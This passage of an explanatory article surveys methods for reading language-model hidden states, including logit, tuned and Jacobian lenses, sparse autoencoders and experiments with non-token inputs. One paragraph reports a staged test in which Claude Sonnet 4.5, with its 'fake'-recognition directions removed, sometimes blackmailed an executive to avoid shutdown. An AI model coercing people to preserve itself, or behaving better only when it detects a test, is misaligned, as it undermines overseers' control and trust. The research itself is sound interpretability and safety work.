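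With only two tokens, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)c^2$, where $c$ is the change in the difference between their scores. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when both tokens have probability 0.5, and 0.0099 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The same small step is therefore about five times as long (25 times in squared length) in the first case. The metric also gives most weight to the plausible tokens, which fits Xu's finding that weak directions of the unembedding matrix can matter a lot for prediction.

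The formula works at every point of the space, so one can use it without knowing where the real states lie. But it measures the length of small steps only. To find the distance between two states that are far apart, one has to add up many small steps along a path, and the result depends on which paths one allows. A manifold would help by restricting the paths to states that the model might plausibly reach.

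For earlier layers, the calculation also requires the derivatives of all the layers in between, and it can extend back to the input vectors. A state in a middle layer also affects later positions through attention. Two such states could therefore give the same prediction for the next token but lead to different texts, a difference that a metric based only on the next token would not detect.

### Could the states collapse into finitely many regions?

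If hidden states lay on a smooth surface, coordinates could describe them in place of a list of words. *How to Tame Your LLM* (Wyss, 2025) argues for something closer to a new list. It describes a language model as a "continuous state machine", with a bounded space of states, a smooth rule for moving to the next state, and a decoder that turns each state into token probabilities. Its main theorem is that this space can be divided into finitely many regions of stable meaning. If the theorem applied to real models, one could in principle list and name the regions.

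The argument uses an operator $P$ that takes any function $f$ of the state and gives its expected value one step later. Wyss assumes that $P$ is compact, which implies that only finitely many of its eigenvalues are larger than any given cutoff, so all but a few patterns fade quickly as the model keeps running. Wyss then assigns each state to whichever remaining pattern is strongest there. This gives finitely many regions, but their number depends on the cutoff, and the construction does not ensure that two states in the same region have similar meanings.

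Compactness is also a very strong assumption. If the model always picks the most likely token, the current state determines the next one and $(Pf)(s) = f(T(s))$, where $T$ is the rule for the next state. In the long run, $f(T(s))$ takes each value as often as $f(s)$ does, so $P$ doesn't shrink any function $f$. Such an operator can be compact only if the model ends up moving among finitely many states, and then the theorem assumes what it is supposed to prove. Wyss proposes averaging over several steps in this case, but that replaces $P$ with a different operator.

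With random sampling, the proof assumes that the next state has a smooth probability density. A real model picks one of the $N$ tokens in its vocabulary, so it can reach at most $N$ next states from any given state, and their distribution has no such density. Wyss's example avoids this problem by adding random noise to the scores and feeding the whole probability distribution back into the model instead of a single token.

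Wyss also assumes ergodicity, which means that the model's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. This is an odd assumption for a language model, because its output is supposed to depend on the prompt.

The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a finite list of meanings, although sharp boundaries between regions do occur in real models. Janiak and colleagues saw the final state jump as they moved an early hidden state along a line, though not in every model family. Jaca and colleagues found that the choice of tokens can also cause jumps. They changed a prompt's embeddings very slightly and let the model continue from both versions. In about 90 percent of cases, the two runs produced the same tokens for a while and differed only in their hidden states. Then their tokens differed at some step, and the runs quickly diverged.

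## How far can hidden states be read through the model's own vocabulary?

Every transformer language model has an unembedding matrix $W$ that gives each token a score from the last hidden state, but the same multiplication works on any vector of the right length. A lens uses this to turn an intermediate hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. There are far too many hidden states to list, but lenses describe them all with the same vocabulary. If lenses work well, researchers can keep using a table of tokens as their reference and don't need a list of all states or coordinates on a surface.

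### The logit lens

The simplest lens dates from a 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. "Logit" is another word for the score of a token. Since a hidden state is a running sum, the last state $h^{(L)}$ is $h^{(l)}$ plus whatever the later layers add. Leaving out those additions and applying the model's usual last steps to $h^{(l)}$ gives the logit lens:

$$\text{softmax}\left(W\, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})\right),$$

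where norm is the rescaling that the model always does before unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, trace the logit lens to this additive structure, which also makes it possible to split the final prediction into contributions from single components.

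*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around the middle of the model, the top tokens are possible but uninformative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer $l$ as in the last layer. This is plausible near the end of the model, where the remaining layers have little to add. The assumption can fail badly in earlier layers, because later layers compute their additions from $h^{(l)}$ and can cancel what it contains.

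Suppose the toy model uses the vectors bank = (1, 1), river = (0, 2) and money = (2, 0) for both embedding and unembedding. It has reached the state (2, 0), and its remaining layers turn every state $(a, b)$ into $(b, a)$ by adding $(b - a,\ a - b)$. The final state is then (0, 2), and the model predicts "river" with a probability of 87 percent. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to (2, 0), gives "money" 87 percent. The state (2, 0) contained everything needed to predict "river", but in different coordinates from those of the last layer.

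In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) compared two ways of decoding the hidden states of a small 12-layer model. In the middle layers, the logit lens decoded with about 5 to 8 percent accuracy. Adding a learned linear map before the unembedding raised the accuracy to between 30 and 36 percent.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a map for each layer. It has a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

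$$Q_l = \text{softmax}\left(W\, \text{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\right).$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring $Q_l$ as close as possible to the model's own final prediction $P$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over all tokens $t$:

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q_l) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q_l(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are the same. No one has to label data, because the target is the model's own output. In the toy example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates makes the divergence zero, so the tuned lens would correctly read (2, 0) as "river".

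The lens is trained to match the model's final answer, but the interesting content of a middle layer is often something else. Suppose the model has to identify Mars, which the prompt doesn't mention, to reach the answer "red", and it ends up giving "red" a probability of 90 percent. A lens that gives 50 percent to "red" and 40 percent to "Mars" in a middle layer has a divergence of about 0.53, and it can remove this penalty by moving the 40 percent to "red". So if the state contains any clue to the answer, training pushes the lens to output the answer and drop the intermediate step.

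This happens in practice. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, compared lenses on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt of this kind, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onward, and "Mars" sometimes appeared further down the list. They also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the matrix $A_l$ had almost no effect, and the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every text.

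The tuned lens doesn't always skip ahead to the model's final answer. Oskin applied one to what individual layers add to the state, using the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". An addition in the sixth of the 12 layers decoded to a list of words that included "opposite", but also "exact", "last" and "after". The logit lens showed nothing related to the answer until the last three layers. These results come from a single prompt.

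### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) announced a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for the change of coordinates, but it computes its matrix from derivatives instead of training it to predict the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also use the lens to compare language models with a theory of human consciousness, but the lens doesn't depend on that comparison.

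Take one text and nudge the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$. This changes the last hidden state at the same position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. For each $t'$, a Jacobian describes the effect. Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_l = \mathop{\operatorname{mean}}_{\text{texts},\ t,\ t' \ge t} \ \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}.$$

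The result is one matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns for each layer. (For Sonnet 4.5, they take the derivatives of the next-to-last layer's states, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.) To read a state, one multiplies it by this matrix and then unembeds it as usual:

$$\text{softmax}\left(W\, \text{norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\right).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the toy example, the Jacobian of the remaining layers is the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, so the J-lens also reads (2, 0) as "river".

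The product $W J_l$ has one row for each token $t$, called the token's J-lens vector $v_t$. Apart from the rescaling, the token's score is the dot product $v_t \cdot h^{(l)}$. So the J-lens gives each layer a table much like word2vec's, with one vector for each token in a finite vocabulary. These vectors are in the same space as the layer's hidden states, so one can compare any state with every row, although the states themselves are still not in the table. This is the strongest argument that vocabulary-based analysis, which works for static embeddings, still works for hidden states.

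The averaging keeps effects that are consistent across texts and removes those that aren't. Suppose that moving a state in one direction raises the score of "money" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero. Another direction that raises the score of "bank" by 1 in every text keeps its full effect, although it is weaker in any given text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes this precise. It shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are both large and consistent, from one context to another and across the distances between $t$ and $t'$. A direction that matters a lot but does different things in different texts can therefore go missing from the readout. (Jacobians computed for one particular input keep such effects, but they apply only to that input.)

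The average also gives equal weight to pairs of positions that differ greatly in importance. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest Jacobians belong mostly to pairs where $t$ and $t'$ are the same position or one of them is among a few special positions. It proposes building the lens from only the strongest pairs and treating the rest as noise. The choice of pairs may not matter much for the main results, since Gurnee and colleagues found fairly similar performance across several versions, including one that counts only effects on later positions. The J-lens beat the other two lenses even with only 10 texts.

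That ranking is based on six sets of prompts where the model needs an intermediate concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. On the "Mars" prompt, it gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as it moved up through the layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but in layers below 58 percent of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst.

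The J-lens multiplies the whole state by a derivative, but a derivative describes the effect of small changes. The later layers are not linear, and Janiak and colleagues' experiments show that the effect of moving a state can change suddenly. The mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee a good readout, so the readout has to be tested by changing the state and seeing what the model does.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

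Completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues found it in the J-lens readout of Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. *J-Space* reports a similar result with its own prompt in Gemma 3 4B, where "spiders" was the top token in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens gave anything useful.

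A list of top tokens is fairly weak evidence, since a reader who knows the answer is likely to notice the words that fit. Gurnee and colleagues therefore exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the model. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and computed how much of each the state contains:

$$c = V^{+} h,$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which avoids counting twice whatever the two vectors have in common. They then swapped the two numbers in $c$ to get $c'$, and replaced the state with

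$$h' = h + V(c' - c).$$

For example, if the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn the state (3, 0.5, 7) into (0.5, 3, 7), leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged. Applying the swap at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

The swap could have worked simply because the vector for "spider" also contained some of "8" and the one for "ant" some of "6", so that exchanging them changed the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers themselves. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. Across 50 prompts with one unspoken step, the concept swap produced the right new answer in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in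 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A harder test is whether one swap works for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and in this example it did. Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 such trials, 48 in each of four categories. The model's top answer was correct for the new concept in 76 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53 percent.

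The success rate varied widely between categories. At ordinary strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, 34 of 96 with months or animals, and none of the 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had barely appeared in the readout. For small numbers, this may mean that the model calculates with something other than the J-lens vectors, or that its direction for "three" differs from the one the lens assigns to that token.

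The readout can also contain judgements that a model doesn't express. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the prompt. With its states unchanged, the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71 percent of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When they removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and about 25 related tokens, the model said the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

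### How much of a state is made of words?

The vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so the J-lens vectors can usually be combined to produce any state. Asking whether a state can be written in terms of tokens is therefore meaningless. It also follows that the same state can be written in more than one way. In the toy model's table, (1, 1) is the vector for "bank", but it is also half of "river" plus half of "money".

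Gurnee and colleagues deal with this by allowing only a few tokens at a time, and only positive amounts of each. They call the set of vectors that can be built this way the J-space. To decide how many tokens to allow, they added J-lens vectors to the description of a state one by one until the next vector improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they stopped at a median of about 25 vectors.

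These 25 ideas overlap. After the model had read just "shark" in a list, the readout already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the words in the list were unrelated, the readout included only about six of them at a time across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

With the median number of vectors, the description never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions explained. By this measure, at least, most of a hidden state can't be described with a few single tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so the lens's construction doesn't guarantee such a small share.

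A small share of the variance can still have a large effect, as Xu found for the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by splitting a concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and a remainder. They told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to switch its choice to another item using only one of the two parts. The part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while the remainder did so in 5 percent.

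They scaled both parts to the same length, which increased the J-space part's length relative to the remainder nearly fourfold. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect at equal lengths, but not that it has more effect at the parts' natural lengths. Another test supports their conclusion more directly. When they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder had no effect, so any influence it had must have passed through the J-space.

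### What the J-lens misses

The same experiments show that a model also uses information that doesn't pass through the J-space. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

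An experiment on line length shows this more clearly. The input text had line breaks at a regular width, and the model could continue it correctly only by tracking each line's length. The swap replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the readout | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | The line breaks in the same place |
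| Give the length of a line | At 20 positions | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | "F" becomes "S" |

The model has the information in all three cases, but number words appear in the J-lens readout only when it needs the number for an answer or a further step. Someone who used the lens on the first task would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't counting. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues don't think the lens is sufficient to detect harmful plans, since a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without any related words in the readout.

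Concepts without a single-token name are another gap. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate entries that the reader has to put together. To get vectors for longer words, Gurnee and colleagues wrote a different kind of lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they collected texts that stop just before $w$ would come next and averaged the model's states at the last position. With $\mu_w$ as this average, $\mu$ as the average over all words, and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the states, the vector for the word is

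$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever word comes next. The method worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse with length. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But these vectors also predict the next word, and like the tuned lens they sometimes skip to the answer.

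Adding words to the table doesn't capture the relations between them. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which words go together, or whether the hidden state represents a connection as true or doubtful. Methods that use a language model to describe a hidden state in sentences can express such relations, but they have other problems.

In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian is too crude an approximation so far from the output. Even in the middle layers, they can't interpret some readouts.

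### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't use the vocabulary at all. It is a small separate network that learns its own list of directions from a model's hidden states, and describes each state as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0.$$

Here the $f_j$ are the learned directions, called features, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero for any given state. Training rewards a close match with $h$ and discourages using many features at once. Zhang and colleagues explain that there are far more features than coordinates because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, giving each concept a direction only nearly at right angles to the others. As a result, single coordinates often respond to several unrelated things.

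A sparse autoencoder's description of a hidden state has the same form as a description in J-lens vectors. But each J-lens vector belongs to a token from the start, while the autoencoder's features have no labels until researchers work out what they stand for, usually by looking at the texts where each feature is most active. Labelling features this way takes much more work than computing an average Jacobian, and the labels can be wrong, but the features don't have to match any token.

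Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to check how much the J-lens leaves out. They passed each feature through the J-lens and measured how sharp the readout was, meaning how concentrated the scores were on a few tokens. One feature with a sharp readout had top tokens such as "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím". It was active on phrases like "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model wasn't about to write "limit". At most about 15 percent of the features in any layer had a sharp readout, after excluding those that simply promote the next token.

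The other features mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. One was active on the loop variable of a program that counts down, and another on the first digit of a page range in a citation. These features are easy to describe in a phrase, but no single token describes them, and the J-lens gave unrelated words. The 15 percent is only a rough estimate, because a sparse autoencoder may not split a model's states into the right features. Like the variance measurement, though, it indicates that most of what a hidden state contains lies outside the vocabulary.

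### Lenses for every part of a model

Most lenses read the hidden state after each layer, but the attention and feed-forward steps produce vectors of the same length, so these can have their own lenses too. This is difficult in large models because each tuned lens needs a matrix of $d \times d$ numbers, which is 67 million numbers in Llama-3.3-70B, where $d$ is 8,192. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses for this model, six for each of its 80 layers and two more. With full matrices, these would have had 32 billion parameters, almost half as many as the model.

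Their method, OmniLens, restricts each matrix to the form

$$A_l = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} B C,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $C$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. With $r = 64$, each lens has about 1 million parameters, and all 482 together have half a billion. OmniLens also saves memory during training by computing the divergence from a selection of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. One version always includes the most likely tokens and draws a random sample of the others, weighted so that the result is correct on average.

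The smaller lenses are a good substitute for full-sized tuned lenses near the end of a model, but not at the beginning. In the smallest GPT-2, the two gave the same top token 89 percent of the time in the last layer and only 57 percent of the time in the first. Even when the smaller lenses had as many parameters as the full-sized ones, they agreed only 79 percent of the time on average across layers. The top token for an early hidden state therefore depends a good deal on which lens one trains.

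With lenses throughout the model, researchers could compare where a behaviour is visible with where they can change it. Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for toxic words in the readouts of six kinds of component, then subtracted a "toxicity" direction from each kind in turn. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the outputs of the feed-forward steps had the fewest toxic words in their readouts, but subtracting the direction there reduced toxicity the most. Subtracting it from the inputs to the same steps, whose readouts had many toxic words, made the model more toxic.

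Across the six kinds of component, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.43. With only six points, that could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that visible toxicity is generally a bad guide. The individual results still show that a word in a readout doesn't by itself identify a good place to intervene.

### Models built to be readable

One can also design a model whose parts are easier to read than an ordinary model's hidden states. Backpack models, from 2023, were an early attempt. According to Oskin, they represent each token as a sum of "sense vectors" with non-negative weights, and a linear map can decode each sense vector into words. This brings the model closer to a table with several rows per word, where context determines how much of each row to use. Backpack models performed about as well as GPT-2, which was already old by then.

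Oskin's legible transformers change the feed-forward and attention steps instead. In an ordinary feed-forward step, the intermediate numbers can take almost any value and have no fixed meaning. Oskin computes two sets of numbers between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, and combines them as

$$A \times B \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \times (1 - B).$$

If a number near 1 means "present" and a number near 0 means "absent", the first product means "A and B" and the second means "A and not B". The attention values have a similar form.

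This reading works only if the numbers stay close to 0 or 1. An obvious way to achieve that is to add a penalty $v(1 - v)$ for each number $v$, which is largest at one half. It backfired, because for a number with mean $\mu$ the average penalty is

$$\operatorname{mean}\, v(1 - v) = \mu(1 - \mu) - \operatorname{var}(v).$$

The penalty is zero for a number that switches between 0 and 1 depending on the text, which is what Oskin wanted, but also for one that is always 0 or always 1. Training mostly produced numbers stuck at one value. Only 2 percent of the feed-forward numbers remained useful detectors, and perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 without a penalty on the feed-forward numbers (lower is better). Oskin then added a second penalty for numbers that hardly vary, which lowered perplexity to 144.

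In the most readable version, 78 percent of the feed-forward numbers were clear detectors, usually near 0 or 1 and varying with the text. Oskin reports that quality stayed on a par with a conventional model. Greater readability may have lowered quality slightly, since a version trained with less pressure to be readable got 24.9 percent of LAMBADA questions right, against 23.2 percent for the most readable one. But each version was trained only once, so the difference could also be noise. All the models had 125 million parameters, so it is not yet known whether the approach works at the size of current models.

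The logit lens could decode the effects of only 38.7 percent of the feed-forward units, about half of the clear detectors, into a recognisable category of words. The true share may be higher, since the logit lens is unreliable in the middle layers. Oskin found that features tied to particular tokens tended to have their own unit, while abstract concepts were spread over many units and became readable as words only in the last few layers.

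## What does a model do with an input vector that matches no token?

Lenses use the vocabulary to read vectors that a model has computed. One can also give a model input vectors that match no token in its vocabulary, since its layers accept any vectors of the right length.

A non-token vector is an input vector that is not the embedding of any token. The model's output for such a vector need not make sense, because ordinary training only gives the model rows of the embedding matrix as input. A model might treat the midpoint between two words' embeddings as a mixture of the two, as a third word, or as noise.

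Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested this on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They either replaced a token's embedding with a vector between two embeddings, or kept the embedding but changed how much the token counts, which they call its duration.

### Tokens with a duration

Marro and colleagues treat a text as a function of time. In place of a list of vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$, imagine a signal that holds the value $x_1$ for a while, then jumps to $x_2$, and so on:

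$$x(t) = x_s \quad \text{for } a_s \le t < b_s.$$

The duration of token $s$ is $d_s = b_s - a_s$. In ordinary text every token lasts for one unit of time.

Attention normally takes a weighted sum over tokens. For a signal, the sum becomes an integral over all the time so far:

$$y(t) = \frac{\int_0^t \exp(q(t) \cdot k(s) / \sqrt{m})\, v(s)\, ds}{\int_0^t \exp(q(t) \cdot k(s) / \sqrt{m})\, ds}.$$

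The signal is constant while a token lasts, so the token's key and value are constant too. Integrating over that stretch just multiplies the token's usual term by its duration. At the end of token $i$, the formula is therefore

$$a_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} d_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} d_j \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}.$$

If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. Marro and colleagues call the extended model a continuous causal transformer ("causal" means that each position uses only the text up to that point). It needs no retraining, because the query, key and value matrices stay the same. They add $\log d_j$ to each attention score before the softmax, which multiplies the exponential of that score by $d_j$.

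The toy model shows what a duration does. It ignores position, and "bank" has the same dot product with every token, so the durations alone decide the weights. Take the text "river bank bank bank bank", and give "river" a duration of 1 and each "bank" a duration of 0.5. At the last position, the four "bank" tokens together get a weight of

$$\frac{4 \times 0.5}{4 \times 0.5 + 1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

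In "river bank bank", with full durations, the two "bank" tokens also get a combined attention weight of 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. After one attention step, the last state is exactly the same for four half-duration "bank" tokens as for two full ones, (1.67, 2.33). Four full "bank" tokens would give (1.8, 2.2).

In a deeper model, the match is only approximate. The two whole "bank" tokens end up in the states (1.5, 2.5) and (1.67, 2.33). The four half tokens end up in these two states and in (1.33, 2.67) and (1.6, 2.4), because each attends to a different amount of earlier text, so the next attention step averages over a slightly different set of vectors.

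### Counting shortened words

Marro and colleagues asked Llama3-8B how many fruits a sentence mentions when the sentence is just "apple" four times. The model answered 4 when the tokens had their full durations. As the researchers shortened the four "apple" tokens, its most likely answer fell to 3, then 2, then 1. This is unsurprising because, under the attention formula, four tokens with a duration of 0.5 have almost the same effect as two ordinary ones.

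They repeated the test with 200 such questions, shortening the repeated words to as little as a tenth of their normal duration. For each question, they counted the different digits that the model gave as its top answer across all durations. A model that responded only to the number of tokens would give the same answer at every duration. On average, the models gave 2.9 times as many different answers as that.

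The same thing happened with whole sentences. In one passage, Alice buys milk, an apple, a potato and a loaf of bread, each in its own sentence. When Marro and colleagues shortened these four sentences, the models answered as if Alice had bought fewer items. In a larger test, the researchers asked how many steps each of 200 how-to tutorials had. They report 205 percent more answers than the constant reply would give.

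The 190 percent figure includes every digit that ranked first, while the 205 percent figure includes only digits from 1 up to the true number.

| Task | Extra answers, all digits | Extra answers, only 1 to the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | 190% | 170% |
| Steps in a tutorial | 228% | 205% |

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With repeated words and only the expected digits, Llama 3 gave 3.56 times as many answers as a constant reply would, but the first Gemma model gave 1.34 times as many.

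The hypothesis that the reply stays constant is rather easy to reject, because shortening a token reduces its weight in every attention step. The output would therefore probably change even if the model had no sensible way to handle the shortened token. The order of the answers is more informative than their number. A model could go directly from 4 to 1, with the probability of "4" falling and that of "1" rising without any other digit ever being the most likely answer.

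An experiment with addition gives further evidence that the answers are systematic. The first digit of 24 + 13 is 3. When Marro and colleagues shortened the tokens "1" and "3", Llama2-13B switched to 2, as if it were adding a one-digit number to 24. They repeated this on 100 word problems, shortening each of the two numbers in turn, and kept only the cases where the model originally got the first digit right. In 79 percent of these, the model switched to a digit consistent with dropping part of the shortened number. An unrelated digit was never its top prediction.

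Llama 3 did this in only 26 percent of cases, compared with 77 to 90 percent for the other models. But it has a single token for each two-digit number, so shortening "13" can't turn it into two partial digits. This exception supports the idea that the effect works through tokens.

A model that had learned only to handle one, two, three or four ordinary apples would behave in much the same way as the models Marro and colleagues tested, because the attention formula turns the shortened apples into something close to an input it has learned to handle. The results can therefore be explained without their conclusion that language models have a built-in notion of half a token, which humans lack.

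### Stretching and shifting a text

One of their experiments seems to contradict the formula. Marro and colleagues multiplied all the durations in a text such as "The capital of France is" by the same factor, and the predictions changed considerably. They explain this by the change in the tokens' durations. But if every $d_j$ becomes $c\,d_j$, the factor $c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

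$$\frac{\sum_j c\,d_j \exp(\dots)\, v_j}{\sum_j c\,d_j \exp(\dots)} = \frac{\sum_j d_j \exp(\dots)\, v_j}{\sum_j d_j \exp(\dots)}.$$

It cancels, so the attention weights depend only on the tokens' relative durations. Doubling every duration therefore can't change the output through these weights.

The likely cause is the change in the tokens' positions. In these experiments, a token's position is the sum of the durations before it. The six models use rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Doubling every duration doubles these distances, so the model receives "capital" and "France" four positions apart instead of two, with nothing at the positions in between.

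The results for shifting fit this explanation. Moving the whole text by up to ten positions changes every token's position but not the distances between tokens, and it had almost no effect on the output. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so a shift could matter more there. Its predictions did change more, but its top answer stayed the same for moderate shifts.

Position also complicates the counting results. Four apples with a duration of 0.5 each have the total weight of two apples and take up only two positions. Both changes make the input more like a text with two apples, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Changing the weights while keeping the positions fixed would isolate the effect of weight.

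### Between "apples" and "bananas"

To study vectors between tokens, Marro and colleagues replaced a word in a prompt with

$$(1 - \alpha)\, e_{\text{apples}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{bananas}}$$

and moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Here are the results for Llama 3, with a star in place of the mixed vector:

| Prompt | Output between "apples" and "bananas" |
|---|---|
| Are ★ red? | Changes smoothly from yes to no |
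| Are ★ a fruit? | Yes throughout |
| The most common colour for ★ is | "Green" leads in the middle |
| Repeat the word ★ | Only tokens related to apples or bananas |

The last prompt was a check that the path doesn't pass near a third word, such as "pears". "Green" also appeared in the first Gemma model and in Mistral, and to some extent in Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

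A simpler explanation is that many apples are green, and so are unripe bananas. Suppose a model gives apples a 60 percent chance of being red, 35 percent green and 5 percent yellow, and gives bananas the same numbers with red and yellow swapped. Averaging the two predictions gives 35 percent for green and 32.5 percent each for red and yellow. Green is then the most likely color at the midpoint, even though the model has learned nothing about a third fruit.

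Other pairs of words gave similar results. The models always treated a mixture of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but whether they predicted that it meowed depended on where it lay between the two words. Mixtures of logical operators such as AND and OR produced intermediate truth values, although the models often got even the unmixed operators wrong.

### How much follows from smoothness alone?

A sceptic could reply that this is unsurprising, because a smooth function has to output something between its training points. This explains the result for the question about red well. If the probability of "yes" is high for apples and low for bananas, and it changes continuously, it must take every value in between. A transformer with random weights would also change its output smoothly between any two inputs.

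Continuity does not determine how quickly the change happens. Marro and colleagues measured its speed using 50 pairs of objects, four yes-or-no questions for each pair, and 40 steps along the path. They divided the steepest slope of each probability curve by the curve's total range, which gives 1 for a curve that rises or falls at a constant rate. The average was 6.2, with model averages from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi-3. The typical change is therefore gradual but far from even, and much of it could take place in about a sixth of the path.

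Smoothness also doesn't explain why the answer to "Are ★ a fruit?" stays at "yes". Both ends of the path have the same answer, but a smooth function could easily dip in the middle, where the model was never trained. The absence of a dip suggests that the later layers assign the properties shared by apples and bananas to a whole region, which includes at least the line between them. The word-repetition test also supports this, since the model could have produced an unrelated token at the midpoint but didn't.

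The strongest evidence that the model doesn't simply average the two original predictions comes from the same 50 pairs. In 21 percent of cases, the mixed vector gave a probability of "yes" or "no" that was at least 0.05 outside the range between its values in the two original predictions. The share was 32 percent in Llama 3 and 10 percent in Gemma 2. Averaging would always keep both probabilities within that range.

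In these cases the layers do more than blend two answers, but the result may not be meaningful, since a smooth function can overshoot arbitrarily. To tell, one would need to know whether the overshoots follow a pattern, for example whether a mixture of two red fruits is more reliably red than either fruit alone.

All these inputs lie close to known words. Moving further away gives stranger results.

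### Definitions for random vectors

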